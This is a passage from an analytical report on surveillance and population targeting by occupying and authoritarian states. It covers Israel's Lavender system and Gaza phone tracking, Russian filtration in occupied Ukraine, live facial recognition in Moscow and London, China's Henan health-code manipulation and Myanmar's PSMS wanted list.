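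The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies most of this. It told the Guardian, which published the officers' accounts at the same time as +972, that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict who is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and compile current information on members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack. It also said that information systems only help analysts, who under IDF directives must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the IDF's additional restrictions.

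In the rest of its reply, the IDF defends its strikes. It says that Hamas places fighters and equipment among civilians and uses them as human shields, and that the IDF attacks only military targets and investigates exceptional incidents. It considers members of an organised armed group lawful targets and says its policy on this did not change during the war. It says it weighs the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each strike individually, not by category, and does not attack if the harm would be excessive. Because commanders make that judgment on what they know beforehand, it argues that the results of a strike are not the proper test. It says it chooses munitions to reduce harm to civilians and that the clear majority are guided. It describes unguided bombs as standard weapons in developed armies and says its aircraft calculate a release point to drop them precisely. It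 "outright rejects" the claim that it had any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The version in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) opens with a sentence missing from the IDF's own page. In that sentence, the IDF calls some of the claims baseless and says others reflect a misunderstanding of its directives and of international law.

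Much of the IDF's reply describes what its directives require, while the officers described what people did, so the two accounts conflict less than they appear to. The army could require analysts to verify every target even if some spent only 20 seconds doing so. Its denial that it uses AI to predict who is a terrorist is harder to accept. In his February 2023 talk, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a tool for "finding new terrorists" that rates people by their similarity to known ones, and said the army first used it in Gaza in 2021. He also insisted that people make the final decisions. The database may only store ratings that another program produces, in which case the IDF's description of Lavender would be accurate but not very informative.

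The anonymous officers are good witnesses to what they checked, how long it took and what their superiors demanded, and some of what they said reflects badly on them. Four of the six gave the figure of 37,000. Not all of them were critics, since B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. But six people can't establish how every unit behaved, and an officer who looks at a name for 20 seconds can't know how often the software is right. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence, though it did confirm that the army has a tool that works like "Where's Daddy?". RUSI concludes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection.

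### A million phones

The best evidence of how much the army recorded in Gaza concerns a different tool, a live map that used phone signals to monitor the evacuation of the north. The army ordered everyone there to leave in October 2023, and officers showed the map to journalists. Human Rights Watch compared reports that the system was tracking more than one million phones with the telecommunications ministry's prewar count of 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions in Gaza. By that comparison, the army was tracking roughly 96% or more of the territory's phones.

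Coverage of people was much lower, with about 45 subscriptions for every 100 Gaza residents, partly because so many of them are children. The map also depended on phones being switched on, in a place where Israel had cut off the electricity. It divided Gaza into 620 blocks, with an average of 3,700 people and 1,700 phones in each. If four in five phones ran out of power in a block that nobody had left, about 340 would still appear, and an officer might conclude that 80% of the residents had gone. Human Rights Watch warned of this kind of mistake, which could make an attack seem safe when it wasn't.

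In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be data from this system in the source code of the army's public evacuation website, apparently posted by accident. The data listed each block's population, the attacks so far and the surnames of the largest extended families. The army used the population figures to estimate how many civilians an attack might kill. They matched a ten-year-old census, even though the territory was one of the most closely monitored places in the world.

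Phone towers may show that a man is in his neighbourhood, but they can't reliably show that he is in his house. Human Rights Watch considers neither tower data nor a phone's GPS accurate enough for a precise strike.

Facial recognition became useful in Gaza once soldiers were on the ground to photograph people. Ynetnews relayed a New York Times report in which three unnamed Israeli intelligence officials confirmed that the security services were using it there. Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition* summarises a November 2026 Guardian report, in which leaked documents and military sources indicate that the army moved 3.5 million photographs to an Amazon data centre in early 2024. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* is more cautious, calling the documents "alleged". The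 number of people photographed can't be inferred from this total, because a soldier's app and a checkpoint camera may record the same face many times.

### Storing the calls

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli army's Unit 8200 had been storing recordings of Palestinians' calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, since 2022. People in the unit described its ambition as "a million calls an hour". Leaked Microsoft files showed that servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data by July 2025, enough for about 200 million hours of audio. If all of it were recorded calls, it would amount to about 36 hours for each of the roughly 5.5 million Palestinians in the two territories, but the reporters could not tell how much of the data belonged to the unit.

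The unit had previously kept the calls of tens of thousands of people it already suspected. Once it stored everyone's calls, usually for about a month, officers could listen to past calls by people who had only just drawn their attention. According to one source, when the army wanted to arrest someone without a good enough reason, it found an excuse in the stored calls. This is the clearest support from these territories for the fear that data, once it exists, will be used against people, although in such cases the army had already decided whom to arrest. The same investigation described an older tool, closer to population targeting, that gave West Bank text messages a risk rating based on suspicious words.

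The IDF said Microsoft had not worked with it on storing or processing data. In May 2025, Microsoft had said an internal review found no evidence that its technology was used to harm people in Gaza. After the August report it hired outside lawyers, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, said the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the part about storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had "ceased and disabled" some cloud storage and AI services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry. It reviewed only its own business records, not the customer's files, so its findings don't confirm what the files contained. Its other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, continued.

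The Guardian also reported that Unit 8200 had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article and planned to use Amazon instead. If that is right, the unit lost a supplier and probably some time because of Microsoft's decision, but it kept its archive.

### Filtration in occupied Ukraine

Russian forces had far less data on the Ukrainians they came to rule in 2022, so they stopped and searched people in a procedure they called filtration. In *System of Filtration* (2022), Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab mapped 21 sites in and around Donetsk region used to register, hold, interrogate or imprison people. For *"We Had No Choice"* (2022), Human Rights Watch interviewed people who had been through filtration. Officials had photographed their faces, taken their fingerprints, searched their bags and phones, and asked about their political views and any ties to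 Ukraine's armed forces. The UN human rights office documented similar checks, including body searches in which officials sometimes forced people to undress.

Filtration fits the definition of population targeting because officers examined everyone who came through and picked out some for detention. They didn't need earlier records, since a message to a cousin in the army or a patriotic tattoo, found on the spot, was enough. But the checks required a lot of labour. If a check takes 20 minutes and a site has ten officers who each work ten hours a day, they can process 300 people a day, and a city of 100,000 would take them eleven months. Some people did wait for days or weeks.

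Russia then became able to collect data routinely. In 2022 it rerouted internet traffic in occupied Kherson through Russian networks, and as Ukrainian mobile service disappeared, residents turned to SIM cards from new operators under Russian control. This gave Russia's interception system access to their communications. The authorities also pressed people to take Russian passports, which in effect created a new population register. Under a decree of March 2025, Ukrainians without Russian papers had to legalise their status by 10 September that year or leave. Residents therefore had to identify themselves to the state to keep a home, a pension or a phone line.

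Less is known about street cameras in Russian-occupied Ukraine. Moscow's police have used face recognition against protesters for years, so Russia has the technology, but independent researchers can't walk around Mariupol counting cameras as Amnesty did in Jerusalem.

No public evidence shows automated scoring of residents in occupied Ukraine. In the documented cases, officers made the decisions using phones, questionnaires and lists of names. Software may well have matched fingerprints or faces against those lists, but that would be identification, not scoring. The lack of public evidence is only a weak sign that no scoring took place, since the public learned about Lavender almost three years after the Israeli army reportedly first used a tool of this kind. For now, filtration is a strong counterexample to the idea that targeting a population requires dense data in advance. It can't refute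 the narrower claim that AI targeting requires such data, because nobody has shown that AI chose the people Russia detained.

### What the occupier controls

In all three cases, the occupier controls, or can quickly take over, the population register, the telephone network and the roads. Israel has controlled the Palestinian population register since 1967, and a Palestinian ID number is valid only if Israel recognises it.

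| | West Bank and East Jerusalem | Gaza during the war | Russian-occupied Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Israeli-controlled, with photos that soldiers add | Israeli-controlled, with some old census figures in use | New one, built through filtration and passports |
| Phones | Bulk storage of calls reported | Bulk storage reported, over a million phones tracked | Networks under Russian control, phones searched by hand |
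| Movement | Checkpoints and permits | Closed borders, evacuation orders, later checkpoints | Filtration sites and checkpoints |
| Street cameras | Dense in parts of Hebron and East Jerusalem | A small part of the system | Number unknown |
| Automated scoring | Of text messages, reported | Of nearly all residents, reported | None shown |

Surveillance in Gaza relied mostly on phones and registers rather than street cameras, and in Ukraine mostly on searches by hand. Cameras were used heavily only in Hebron and East Jerusalem, in districts where soldiers or police were close enough to stop a person seen on camera. By sensor density, Gaza would have ranked well below East Jerusalem before October 2023, yet officers reported a score for nearly everyone in Gaza and used the scores to choose whom to kill.

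Wider coverage makes identification more accurate. Each new photo in Red Wolf's database improves the chance of recognising a resident of H2, and the soldier can check the result against an ID card. There was no equivalent document for checking Lavender's ratings. More phone records would not have settled whether a man who used to belong to Hamas, or who helps it without pay, counts as a member. One of the officers raised that question and called the boundary "vague".

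Israel's near-total coverage of Gaza's phones also gave it no warning of the attack on 7 October 2023. The New York Times later reported that Israeli officials had obtained Hamas's battle plan more than a year before the attack but dismissed it as beyond the group's abilities.

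## Cities with many cameras, with and without political targeting

Moscow has about 20 public cameras per 1,000 residents, Seoul 24, Kabul 18 and London 13, but few people would expect the governments of Russia, South Korea, Afghanistan and Britain to use them in the same way. If dense cameras were enough to produce political targeting, these cities should treat dissidents roughly alike. Tehran also belongs in the comparison, because Iran has used street cameras against women who defy its dress code.

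### How people count cameras

These densities come from Comparitech's *The world's most surveilled cities*, a ranking of 150 cities by a technology review website. SecurityInfoWatch's *Comparitech Report Highlights Rise in Global Surveillance, Spotlights U.S. Cities* (2025) dates the current edition to June 2025. Comparitech's researchers took camera totals from government reports, police websites and news articles, some of them several years old, and divided each total by the city's population. They tried to count only public cameras and used the lower figure when two sources disagreed.

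Counting private cameras can greatly increase a city's camera density. Lahore, Pakistan, ranks fifth with 27.7 cameras per 1,000 residents, but 400,000 of its 410,297 cameras are private ones whose locations the authorities have mapped. Without them, Lahore would have 0.7 per 1,000, about half of Tokyo's figure. Atlanta had 15.56 per 1,000 in an earlier edition, according to Security Sales & Integration's *These 6 Cities Are the Most Surveilled in America*. Comparitech's *CCTV surveillance in the most populated cities in the United States* gives Atlanta 124.14, but it also counts police body cameras, dashboard cameras and private cameras in the police network. Most of the eightfold increase probably comes from this wider definition.

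Comparitech divides an estimated 700 million cameras in China by the national population and gives every Chinese city the resulting density, 494.25 per 1,000 people. This implies 6.7 million cameras in Shenzhen, although an earlier report put the number at 1.34 million in 2017, with 16.68 million planned. The method would also give Ürümqi and Shanghai the same density, so its figures can't show whether cameras explain why police behaved so differently in Xinjiang.

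Per-resident figures can also mislead. The City of London has 75 cameras per 1,000 residents, but it is a financial district where few people live and many work. No other London borough reaches 11 per 1,000, so the citywide figure of 13.4 must include tens of thousands of cameras that the borough figures leave out, presumably many of them on trains and buses.

Officials also announce new cameras more readily than they report broken ones. Delhi dropped in the ranking partly because some proposed cameras were never installed, and a camera that stops working may stay in the total for years. Even a working camera may be monitored only by a guard, without software. A city with 20 cameras per 1,000 residents would have just 1.5 per 1,000 connected to software that can recognise people if a quarter were broken and one in ten of the rest were connected. A city with five per 1,000, all working and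 connected, would have more than three times as many.

The table lists camera counts alongside the facts that matter more for political targeting. "Not established" means the question is still open.

| City | Cameras per 1,000 residents (2025) | Live facial recognition | Link to an ID or face database | Legal check | Documented use against protesters or dissidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow | 19.6 | Tests from 2017; metro system fully running since September 2020 | Police photos of people detained at earlier protests (2022) | European Court ruling in 2023, after Russia had left the court's system in 2022 | At least 595 uses by August 2023 |
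| Tehran | No Comparitech figure | Cameras detect dress-code violations (after 2022); face recognition not established | Not established | Not established | Used against women who break the hijab rules |
| London | 13.4 | 231 deployments in 2025, from vans and lamp posts | Watchlist of about 17,000, mainly custody photos (2026) | Police policy, which the High Court upheld in April 2026; no dedicated law as of June 2026 | Cameras on the approaches to a march in May 2026 |
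| Kabul | 18.5 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Seoul | 24.3 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

### Moscow: from one man to a holiday list

Moscow began with face recognition on a small part of its camera network. *Moscow police detain hundreds in 2 years with facial recognition*, a Moscow Times article that seems to date from about 2019, reports that police had caught 90 people with 1,000 courtyard cameras since August 2017. City officials also counted 152 detentions since March 2018 at public events, which may have included concerts and football matches as well as protests. The city planned to have almost 175,000 cameras that year, or about 14 per 1,000 residents, which is close to London's density today. The courtyard trial used less than 1% of that number.

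In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin held a solo demonstration in the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a political activist. In his application to the European Court of Human Rights (*Glukhin v. Russia*, decided in 2023), he said he believed that police monitoring the internet had found pictures of him on a public Telegram channel and used facial recognition to identify him. By his account, they then collected recordings from the stations he had passed through, and several days later used live facial recognition to locate and arrest him. They didn't need to score anyone to do this, because they already had his picture.

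Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition. According to the case summary *European Court of Human Rights: Groundbreaking ruling on facial recognition*, the court inferred that they had because nothing else explained how quickly they identified him and the Russian government did not deny it. The court found that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. Its *Judgment concerning the Russian Federation* (2023) emphasises that his protest was peaceful and endangered nobody. The judges also said that live facial recognition creates an even greater need for safeguards.

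Cocito (2024) reads the ruling in *Glukhin v. Russia* as allowing police to use facial recognition if detailed rules and adequate safeguards are in place. The ruling probably matters less in Moscow than in London, since Russia stopped recognising the court in September 2022. The judges could still decide the case because, as Anastasopoulos and Lian point out, Glukhin had complained before then.

Russian police were detaining people after protests before this became common in Moscow. OVD-Info, a Russian human rights group, counted 219 such detentions across 39 regions in 2018. It recorded 121 during the 2020 protests in the Khabarovsk region, almost twice the number of detentions made at the protests themselves. The tactic reached Moscow in 2021. Amnesty International's *Russia* (2021) reports that in April of that year, police used facial recognition to identify people who had attended a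 rally for the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and detained at least three journalists who had only been reporting on it. Cameras seem to have made an existing tactic easier to use at scale.

In 2022 Russian police started using facial recognition to detain people before they had done anything. OVD-Info (2023) counts at least 595 uses of facial recognition against dissenters, including 141 preventive detentions in 2022. Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022* lists 37 on Victory Day, 9 May, and 43 on Russia Day, 12 June, together more than half of the 141. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *OVD-Info* (2022) reports that officers told some people detained in June that their names were on a "Russia Day bulletin".

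In these detentions, police came close to predicting disposition, but they relied on a simple prediction that someone who has protested before may protest on a holiday. This requires a photo from an earlier arrest and cameras in the metro, not a detailed record of the person's life. Errors also matter little to the police, because they let most people go within hours. They released all but five of the 37 people detained on Victory Day, according to International Press Institute's *Russia*. The science journalist Asya Kazantseva said that before her release in June, police made her write that people with earlier detentions "should not be in the Moscow metro on Russia Day".

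Much of this evidence depends on what officers told the people they stopped. Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters* reports that Reuters interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro, and that officers had indicated to 28 of them that the system had identified them. The officers may have been repeating what they saw on a screen, or may have found it convenient to cite the system. But the accounts agree, and the system clearly had protesters' faces in it. In Human Rights Watch's *Russia uses facial recognition to hunt down draft evaders* (2022), the activist Yulia Zhivtsova recalls that the metro system wrongly flagged her as a draftee, using a photo that police had taken after detaining her at an anti-war protest.

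By the end of 2022, people detained in the Moscow metro had filed 18 lawsuits with OVD-Info's help, asking Russian courts to declare the use of the system unlawful. The courts had not stopped the detentions that year.

### Tehran's cameras and a visible offence

Iran used its cameras for an easier task than Moscow did. Software can tell from a single image whether a woman's hair is uncovered, without any information about her opinions, contacts or past movements. To fine her later, the authorities also need her name, which requires a face database, a number plate or an officer close enough to stop her.

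But this offence is common, which creates the opposite problem to the one with rare dissidents. Suppose that three million women go out in a city each day and one in ten leaves her hair uncovered. Perfect software would produce 300,000 correct alerts a day. If 2,000 officers could each handle 20 alerts a day, they would handle 40,000 and ignore the other 87%, so most of the women would learn that going uncovered usually has no consequences.

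This may help explain why, as Anastasopoulos and Lian report, women kept defying the rules despite the cameras. The cameras also did not prevent the uprising of January 2026.

Iran installed the cameras in response to the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests that began in 2022, so the number of smart cameras in Tehran in 2021 would have been a poor predictor of the 2022 crackdown.

### London: wanted people, and now a march

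A Londoner may appear on camera up to several hundred times a day, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). Police software checks far fewer of those appearances against a list. The Metropolitan Police scanned more than 3.5 million faces during most of 2025, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*, or little more than one scan for every three residents. The force used vans until October 2025, when it also began mounting cameras on lamp posts in Croydon, south London. Even the lamp-post cameras ran only when officers were on the street, according to IET's *Facial recognition pilot in south London leads to 100 arrests*.

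The Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition in London is growing quickly. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) lists three deployments in 2020, 23 in 2023, 180 in 2024 and 231 in 2025. Garbett is a Green Party member of the London Assembly who wants the police to stop using the technology, but the figures are the force's own. The police scanned 1.7 million faces in the first four months of 2026, according to Statewatch's *England* (2026). Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reports plans for permanent cameras on Oxford Street in December, and Big Brother Watch (2026), a civil liberties group, reports that 100 officers are trying out handheld scanners.

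The London cameras compare each passing face with a watchlist of about 17,000 people, most of whose pictures come from police custody. If a face doesn't match, the system immediately deletes its biometric data. The SenseNets database in Xinjiang, by contrast, held a day of location points for a whole population. The London system can find a wanted person without recording where everyone else went, although ordinary cameras may still have filmed them.

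London's police make a serious case for live facial recognition. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, more than a quarter of them of people involved in violence against women and girls. Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the programme, told Reuters about a convicted paedophile, now back in prison, whom the cameras spotted walking hand in hand with an eight-year-old girl.

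The system also appears to be accurate. More than three million scans that year produced ten false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. Even if the only correct alerts were those that led to the 962 arrests, about 1% of all alerts would have been false. If the software had wrongly flagged 1% of passers-by, as in the earlier example of a search for future opponents, it would have produced about 30,000 false alerts.

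These figures don't include people on the watchlist who walked past unnoticed. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people wrongly flagged were black, though the force says the sample is too small to be statistically significant. An earlier mistake occurred in February 2024, when the system matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to a photo of his brother. Officers threatened to arrest Thompson when he refused to give fingerprints.

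The benefit to public safety is harder to measure. During the six-month Croydon trial, more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and police made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the year before. Moscow officials had similarly argued that crime in the metro halved in two and a half years. Neither comparison separates the cameras' effect from other changes. Railway police in London spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces, but this led to only one false match and no direct arrests, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

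Garbett objects that in 2025 the police stopped 925 people and took no further action, nearly as many as the 1,130 they arrested. Many of these stops were probably not errors, because some people on the list are under court restrictions and officers stop them to check that they are complying. But the stops still burden people who have done nothing wrong that day, and the police don't compile what the deployments cost.

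The force claims that 85% of Londoners support the technology, while *'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) reports polling in which most Londoners raised concerns about it. Both can be true, since people can support the technology and still have concerns about it.

For several years the Metropolitan Police could say that they had never used live facial recognition at a protest. Their commissioner, Mark Rowley, said so after the large far-right "Unite the Kingdom" rally in September 2025, according to Jaffer's *Met Police boss explains decision to not use facial recognition*. In May 2026, the force placed cameras on the approaches to another "Unite the Kingdom" march, but not on the route itself. It said it had intelligence that someone who planned to attend might endanger the public. Big Brother Watch replied that an identity check should not become a condition of free speech.

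This falls well short of what happened in Moscow, because the search was for a dangerous person near the march, not for the marchers themselves. But anyone joining the march by that road had to pass the cameras. Statewatch also notes that police routinely film demonstrations and may run facial recognition on the footage afterwards, which is how Glukhin's case began.

### The rules behind London's watchlist

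Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued in court that the police had too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for. In April 2026, the High Court of Justice rejected their claim in *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026), finding that the force's policy sets adequate limits. The policy allows police to use the cameras only at crime hotspots or places where people go missing, to protect events and important sites, or where intelligence suggests a particular wanted person will be. It also restricts who can go on a watchlist and requires officers to consider whether a deployment would discourage lawful protest.

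Thompson and Carlo did not argue that live facial recognition is always unlawful, or that the policy was disproportionate, so the decision leaves those questions open. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, considers the challenge narrow and the unanswered questions significant. An appeal is planned, according to Starkey (2026) in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*.

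The police wrote the policy themselves and could presumably rewrite it. Parliament has not passed a law specifically on live recognition, though the government has promised one. Local politicians have little say. In January 2023, the council in Newham, in east London, called for the police to stop using the technology in the borough, but Garbett counts 31 deployments there since then.

### What divides the cities

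Camera density doesn't explain the difference in political targeting between Moscow and London. When Moscow police arrested Glukhin, the city's planned network was about as dense as London's is now. Seoul has more cameras per resident than Moscow does today.

The contents of the watchlist explain much more. Both police forces compare passers-by with photos they took when they arrested people. London's police list people who are wanted by a court, suspected of a serious crime or under some legal restriction. In Moscow, it was apparently enough to have attended a protest. If London's police added 500 protest organisers to their list, the existing cameras would find them as readily as they find burglars. For now, a written policy, senior officers and judges stand in the way. Moscow's police could also charge people under laws against protest, such as the one against "discrediting" the army,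 which they used against Zhivtsova over a tattoo reading "no to war".

Not everyone would separate London from the authoritarian cities. Privacy International's *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (2026) includes the United Kingdom, alongside Brazil and Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories, among its examples of authoritarian use of facial recognition. That classification makes sense if scanning people who are not suspected of anything is itself the abuse. It is less useful for explaining why one police force detains people for holding a placard while another mostly looks for people who have skipped court.

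Very few of London's 130,000 cameras run live recognition, which also makes the city a weaker counterexample to the claim that dense data is sufficient for repression. A defender of that claim can reply that London has never had the kind of data density that matters. A better test would be London with recognition on thousands of fixed cameras, after ten years and one or two changes of government.

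Seoul could be a stronger test if its cameras are well connected, but we can't tell that from the number of cameras alone. Even if the government hasn't misused them so far, a future one might. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament, which overturned his decree within hours. If the decree had held, the new authorities would have had nearly a quarter of a million cameras at their disposal.

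Kabul has 90,000 cameras, and the Taliban suppress dissent and severely restrict women's lives there. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the cameras contribute, because the Taliban did both in the 1990s without them. To learn whether the cameras add anything, we would need to know whom the police have used them to find and could not have found otherwise.

Five cities chosen because their politics were already familiar can show that cities with many cameras can be policed very differently, but not how likely a densely monitored city is to target dissidents. They also can't separate the effect of independent courts from that of elections, a free press or a war. Even a study of every city with dense cameras would face uneven reporting. Moscow's 141 preventive detentions are known because OVD-Info counted them, and a city where nobody dares to keep such a count may appear to detain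 fewer people than it does.

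## Targeting built on phones, registers and purchased records

Moscow's police used cameras in the metro to stop protesters before they could gather. In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou did much the same by changing the colour of the health codes on people's phones. Myanmar's military catches opponents at roadside checkpoints by typing their ID numbers into a tablet, and US immigration officers have searched for people through tax files, border photographs and location data from phone apps. The last three cases suggest that targeting does not require a city full of street cameras.

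### China's health codes

On 6 February 2020, the government of Hangzhou asked Alibaba, a technology company based there, for a phone program that would let employees return to work during the pandemic. The program went live within four days, according to Cong, in *From Pandemic Control to Data-Driven Governance* (2021), and more than 200 cities adopted similar ones within weeks. CSIS's *China's Novel Health Tracker* reports that 900 million people, or nearly two-thirds of China's population, used a health code within a month on WeChat alone, the messaging app owned by Alibaba's rival Tencent.

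Each user of China's COVID apps entered a name, national ID number, home address, health details and places visited in the past 14 days. The program added records from hospitals, transport services and phone companies, then assigned the person a coloured code. Green allowed free movement, yellow meant a week of quarantine, and red meant two weeks. The records were easy to join because WeChat and Alibaba's payment app, Alipay, already required real names and ID numbers for public services. According to *China's COVID Apps* (Zhong 2022), the travel histories came from the three state-owned phone companies, which had records of the masts each phone had connected to.

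The health codes covered nearly everyone, but they may not have recorded much about each person. The national standards required travel history only down to the district, according to TechNode's *We read the technical standards for China's health code* (2020). They allowed many other data sources but let local authorities choose which to use. When an outbreak began at Beijing's Xinfadi market, officials struggled to trace the people who had been there, which suggests at least some apps did not hold precise locations.

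The code was powerful because people needed it to enter so many places. Shops, stations and housing compounds put up posters with their own QR codes, which visitors scanned to display their colour. Qi Chen (2024), in *Building a Panopticon Through Nodal Governance*, points out that people outside the police, including private guards, estate managers and residents' committees, did most of the work of turning away those with red codes. China had an estimated five million private guards even before the pandemic.

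The standards also left each region to run its own database, set its own risk levels and handle its own complaints. A few officials in one city could therefore change a resident's colour, and the resident would have to appeal to the same city.

### How depositors' codes turned red

In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. Hundreds of depositors travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, in late May and protested outside the banking regulator. They planned to return on Monday 13 June.

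*China's bank run victims planned to protest*, a CNN report by Gan, follows a Beijing technology worker named Liu, who had about 6 million yuan ($890,000) in one of the banks. He arrived on the Sunday with a green health code and a negative test from the day before. When he scanned the poster at the station exit, his code turned red. Police took him to a quarantine hotel, where about 40 depositors had gathered by evening. The next afternoon, officials escorted him onto a train to Beijing and excused him from scanning anything on the way because his code was still red. Their willingness to put him on a train suggests they did not think he was infectious.

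The city's discipline inspectors later explained part of the method. Two senior officials decided to give the depositors red codes, and three other people arranged for a depositor's health code to turn red when the depositor scanned the code for a site in Henan. The change affected 1,317 depositors, 446 in Henan and 871 elsewhere. Chen Huizhi's *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* reports that people outside the province had scanned Zhengzhou site codes that others had shared. Many were presumably checking whether they were on the list. Qiu, a teacher in Jiangsu, checked by scanning a photo of a code and got a red result, while his wife's phone stayed green.

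The two officials who made the decision received the heaviest penalties, as listed in China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*:

| Person | Position | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Feng Xianbin | Head of social governance at the city's epidemic command centre, and a senior party official for political and legal affairs | Dismissal from party and government posts |
| Zhang Linlin | Feng's deputy, and head of the city's Communist Youth League | Serious party warning and demotion |
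| Chen Chong | One of two officials responsible for social stability and health-code management | Serious demerit |
| Zhao Yong | The other of those two officials | Demerit |
| Yang Yaohuan | Deputy manager of Zhengzhou Big Data Development | Demerit |

The inspectors did not explain how these officials got the names of the banks' customers. That list was the only new thing the officials needed, because the rest of the system was already in place. A lawyer quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Fears of data abuse as Chinese health code turns red* argued that officials must have obtained the depositors' personal information, and that doing so was illegal.

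The method mostly reached the people the officials wanted, with some errors. One depositor told Sixth Tone, in *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, that the codes of four relatives on the same household registration had also turned red. Someone may have matched households in some cases and individuals in others, which would explain why Qiu's wife was not affected.

The officials did not need AI to identify dissidents. The health code's software was designed to estimate infection risk, and they overrode its result. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe the code in this episode as a switch that officials could flip. Losing access to savings at a particular bank already predicted protest well enough, so officials did not have to search the population for likely protesters. Still, every depositor's phone had to produce a code that guards would enforce, which was possible only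 because nearly everyone in China carried one.

### What stopped it, and what didn't

Rules against such misuse already existed. In early 2020, according to Zhong, China's cyberspace authorities stressed that nobody should use personal information from the pandemic response for other purposes. Xie Yang, a human rights lawyer, had made an earlier complaint in November 2021, saying his code turned red on the morning he was due to fly to Shanghai to visit the mother of an imprisoned citizen journalist.

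Publicity was more effective than the rules. By Tuesday 14 June the story had spread widely online and depositors' codes were starting to turn green again, eight days before the inspectors announced the penalties. Even Hu Xijin, the former editor of a nationalist state newspaper, warned that such tricks would damage public support for epidemic control. Because the officials had used a tool that more than a billion people depended on, many people who had never heard of the banks had reason to be angry.

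But the punishments may not have ended the practice. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) quotes depositors whose codes turned red again on 7 July, the night before around 400 people planned to arrive in Zhengzhou. The city blamed "technical issues" during a system upgrade. Several codes turned green soon after their owners phoned the city hotline, which could mean either that the fault was easy for staff to fix or that officials didn't want another scandal.

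The red codes disrupted one demonstration in June but did not solve the problem that had caused it. On 10 July, thousands of people gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch, according to PTS's *Chinese Bank Depositors Face Police in Angry Protest*. The crowd was larger than the one in May.

The official figures come from a city investigating its own staff. They are probably good evidence that the manipulation happened, since the city had a strong reason to deny it, but weaker evidence that it was the idea of two officials or that it affected only 1,317 people.

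### Myanmar's wanted list

The Myanmar military started with much worse data. When it seized power in February 2021, its records on the population were scattered across paper archives full of errors and duplicates. Frontier Myanmar's *Electronic oppression* (2025) describes how the immigration ministry began uploading these records in 2022, which it claimed covered 52 million citizens. Officials collected biometrics and later began issuing documents with a unique ten-digit number. They also marked the people the authorities wanted to arrest.

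Officers have checked travellers against this database at airports and passport offices since at least 2023, and at highway checkpoints since March 2025. The tool they use is widely known as the Person Scrutinization and Monitoring System (PSMS). A police officer told Frontier Myanmar that the same screening takes place at hotels and guest houses, and that his colleagues call it the "fugitive arrest machine".

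The national ID number links the records. Since 2022, owners have also had to register every SIM card with an ID number, an address and a photo of their face, according to Human Rights Myanmar's *Privacy violations and discrimination in Myanmar*. Fulcrum's *Myanmar's Digital Authoritarianism* reports that PSMS also checks profiles linked to SIM cards. People who are checked can be arrested or turned back. When Ko Kaung Naing Oo, a striking civil servant, tried to cross the border at Tachileik, an immigration officer scanned his card and showed him the words "Black List" on the screen. The officer did not arrest him but would not let him leave, according to BNI's *Junta Uses PSMS System to Track and Arrest Opponents*.

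The most widely quoted figure is 1,657 arrests between 7 March and 21 May 2025, or about 22 a day. Human Rights Myanmar presents it as the result of a nationwide system. Frontier Myanmar traces it to police in Mandalay Region alone, so it could understate arrests across the country. Frontier Myanmar adds that the figure includes alleged deserters and people whom the police described as common criminals, which means it could also overstate the number of dissidents arrested.

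Some individual cases are clearly political. Progressive Voice's *Digital Tyranny* (2025) describes a university student whom police stopped in May 2025 on the road to Taunggyi, in Shan State. When officers scanned her ID card, they found that the database listed her for financing terrorism three years before, which she had not known. Days earlier, officers at a checkpoint elsewhere in the state had caught a 25-year-old from Yangon in the same way.

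By February 2026, Mizzima's *Myanmar junta deploys AI-powered Russian and Chinese tracking system* (2026) was citing a resistance group's warning that the system targeted 50,000 people. If that is right, about one citizen in 1,000 is on the list. If wanted people travel as often as everyone else, a bus carries 40 passengers, and each check takes a minute, police would have to check 26 full buses, on average, to find one wanted person. That would take one officer more than 17 hours.

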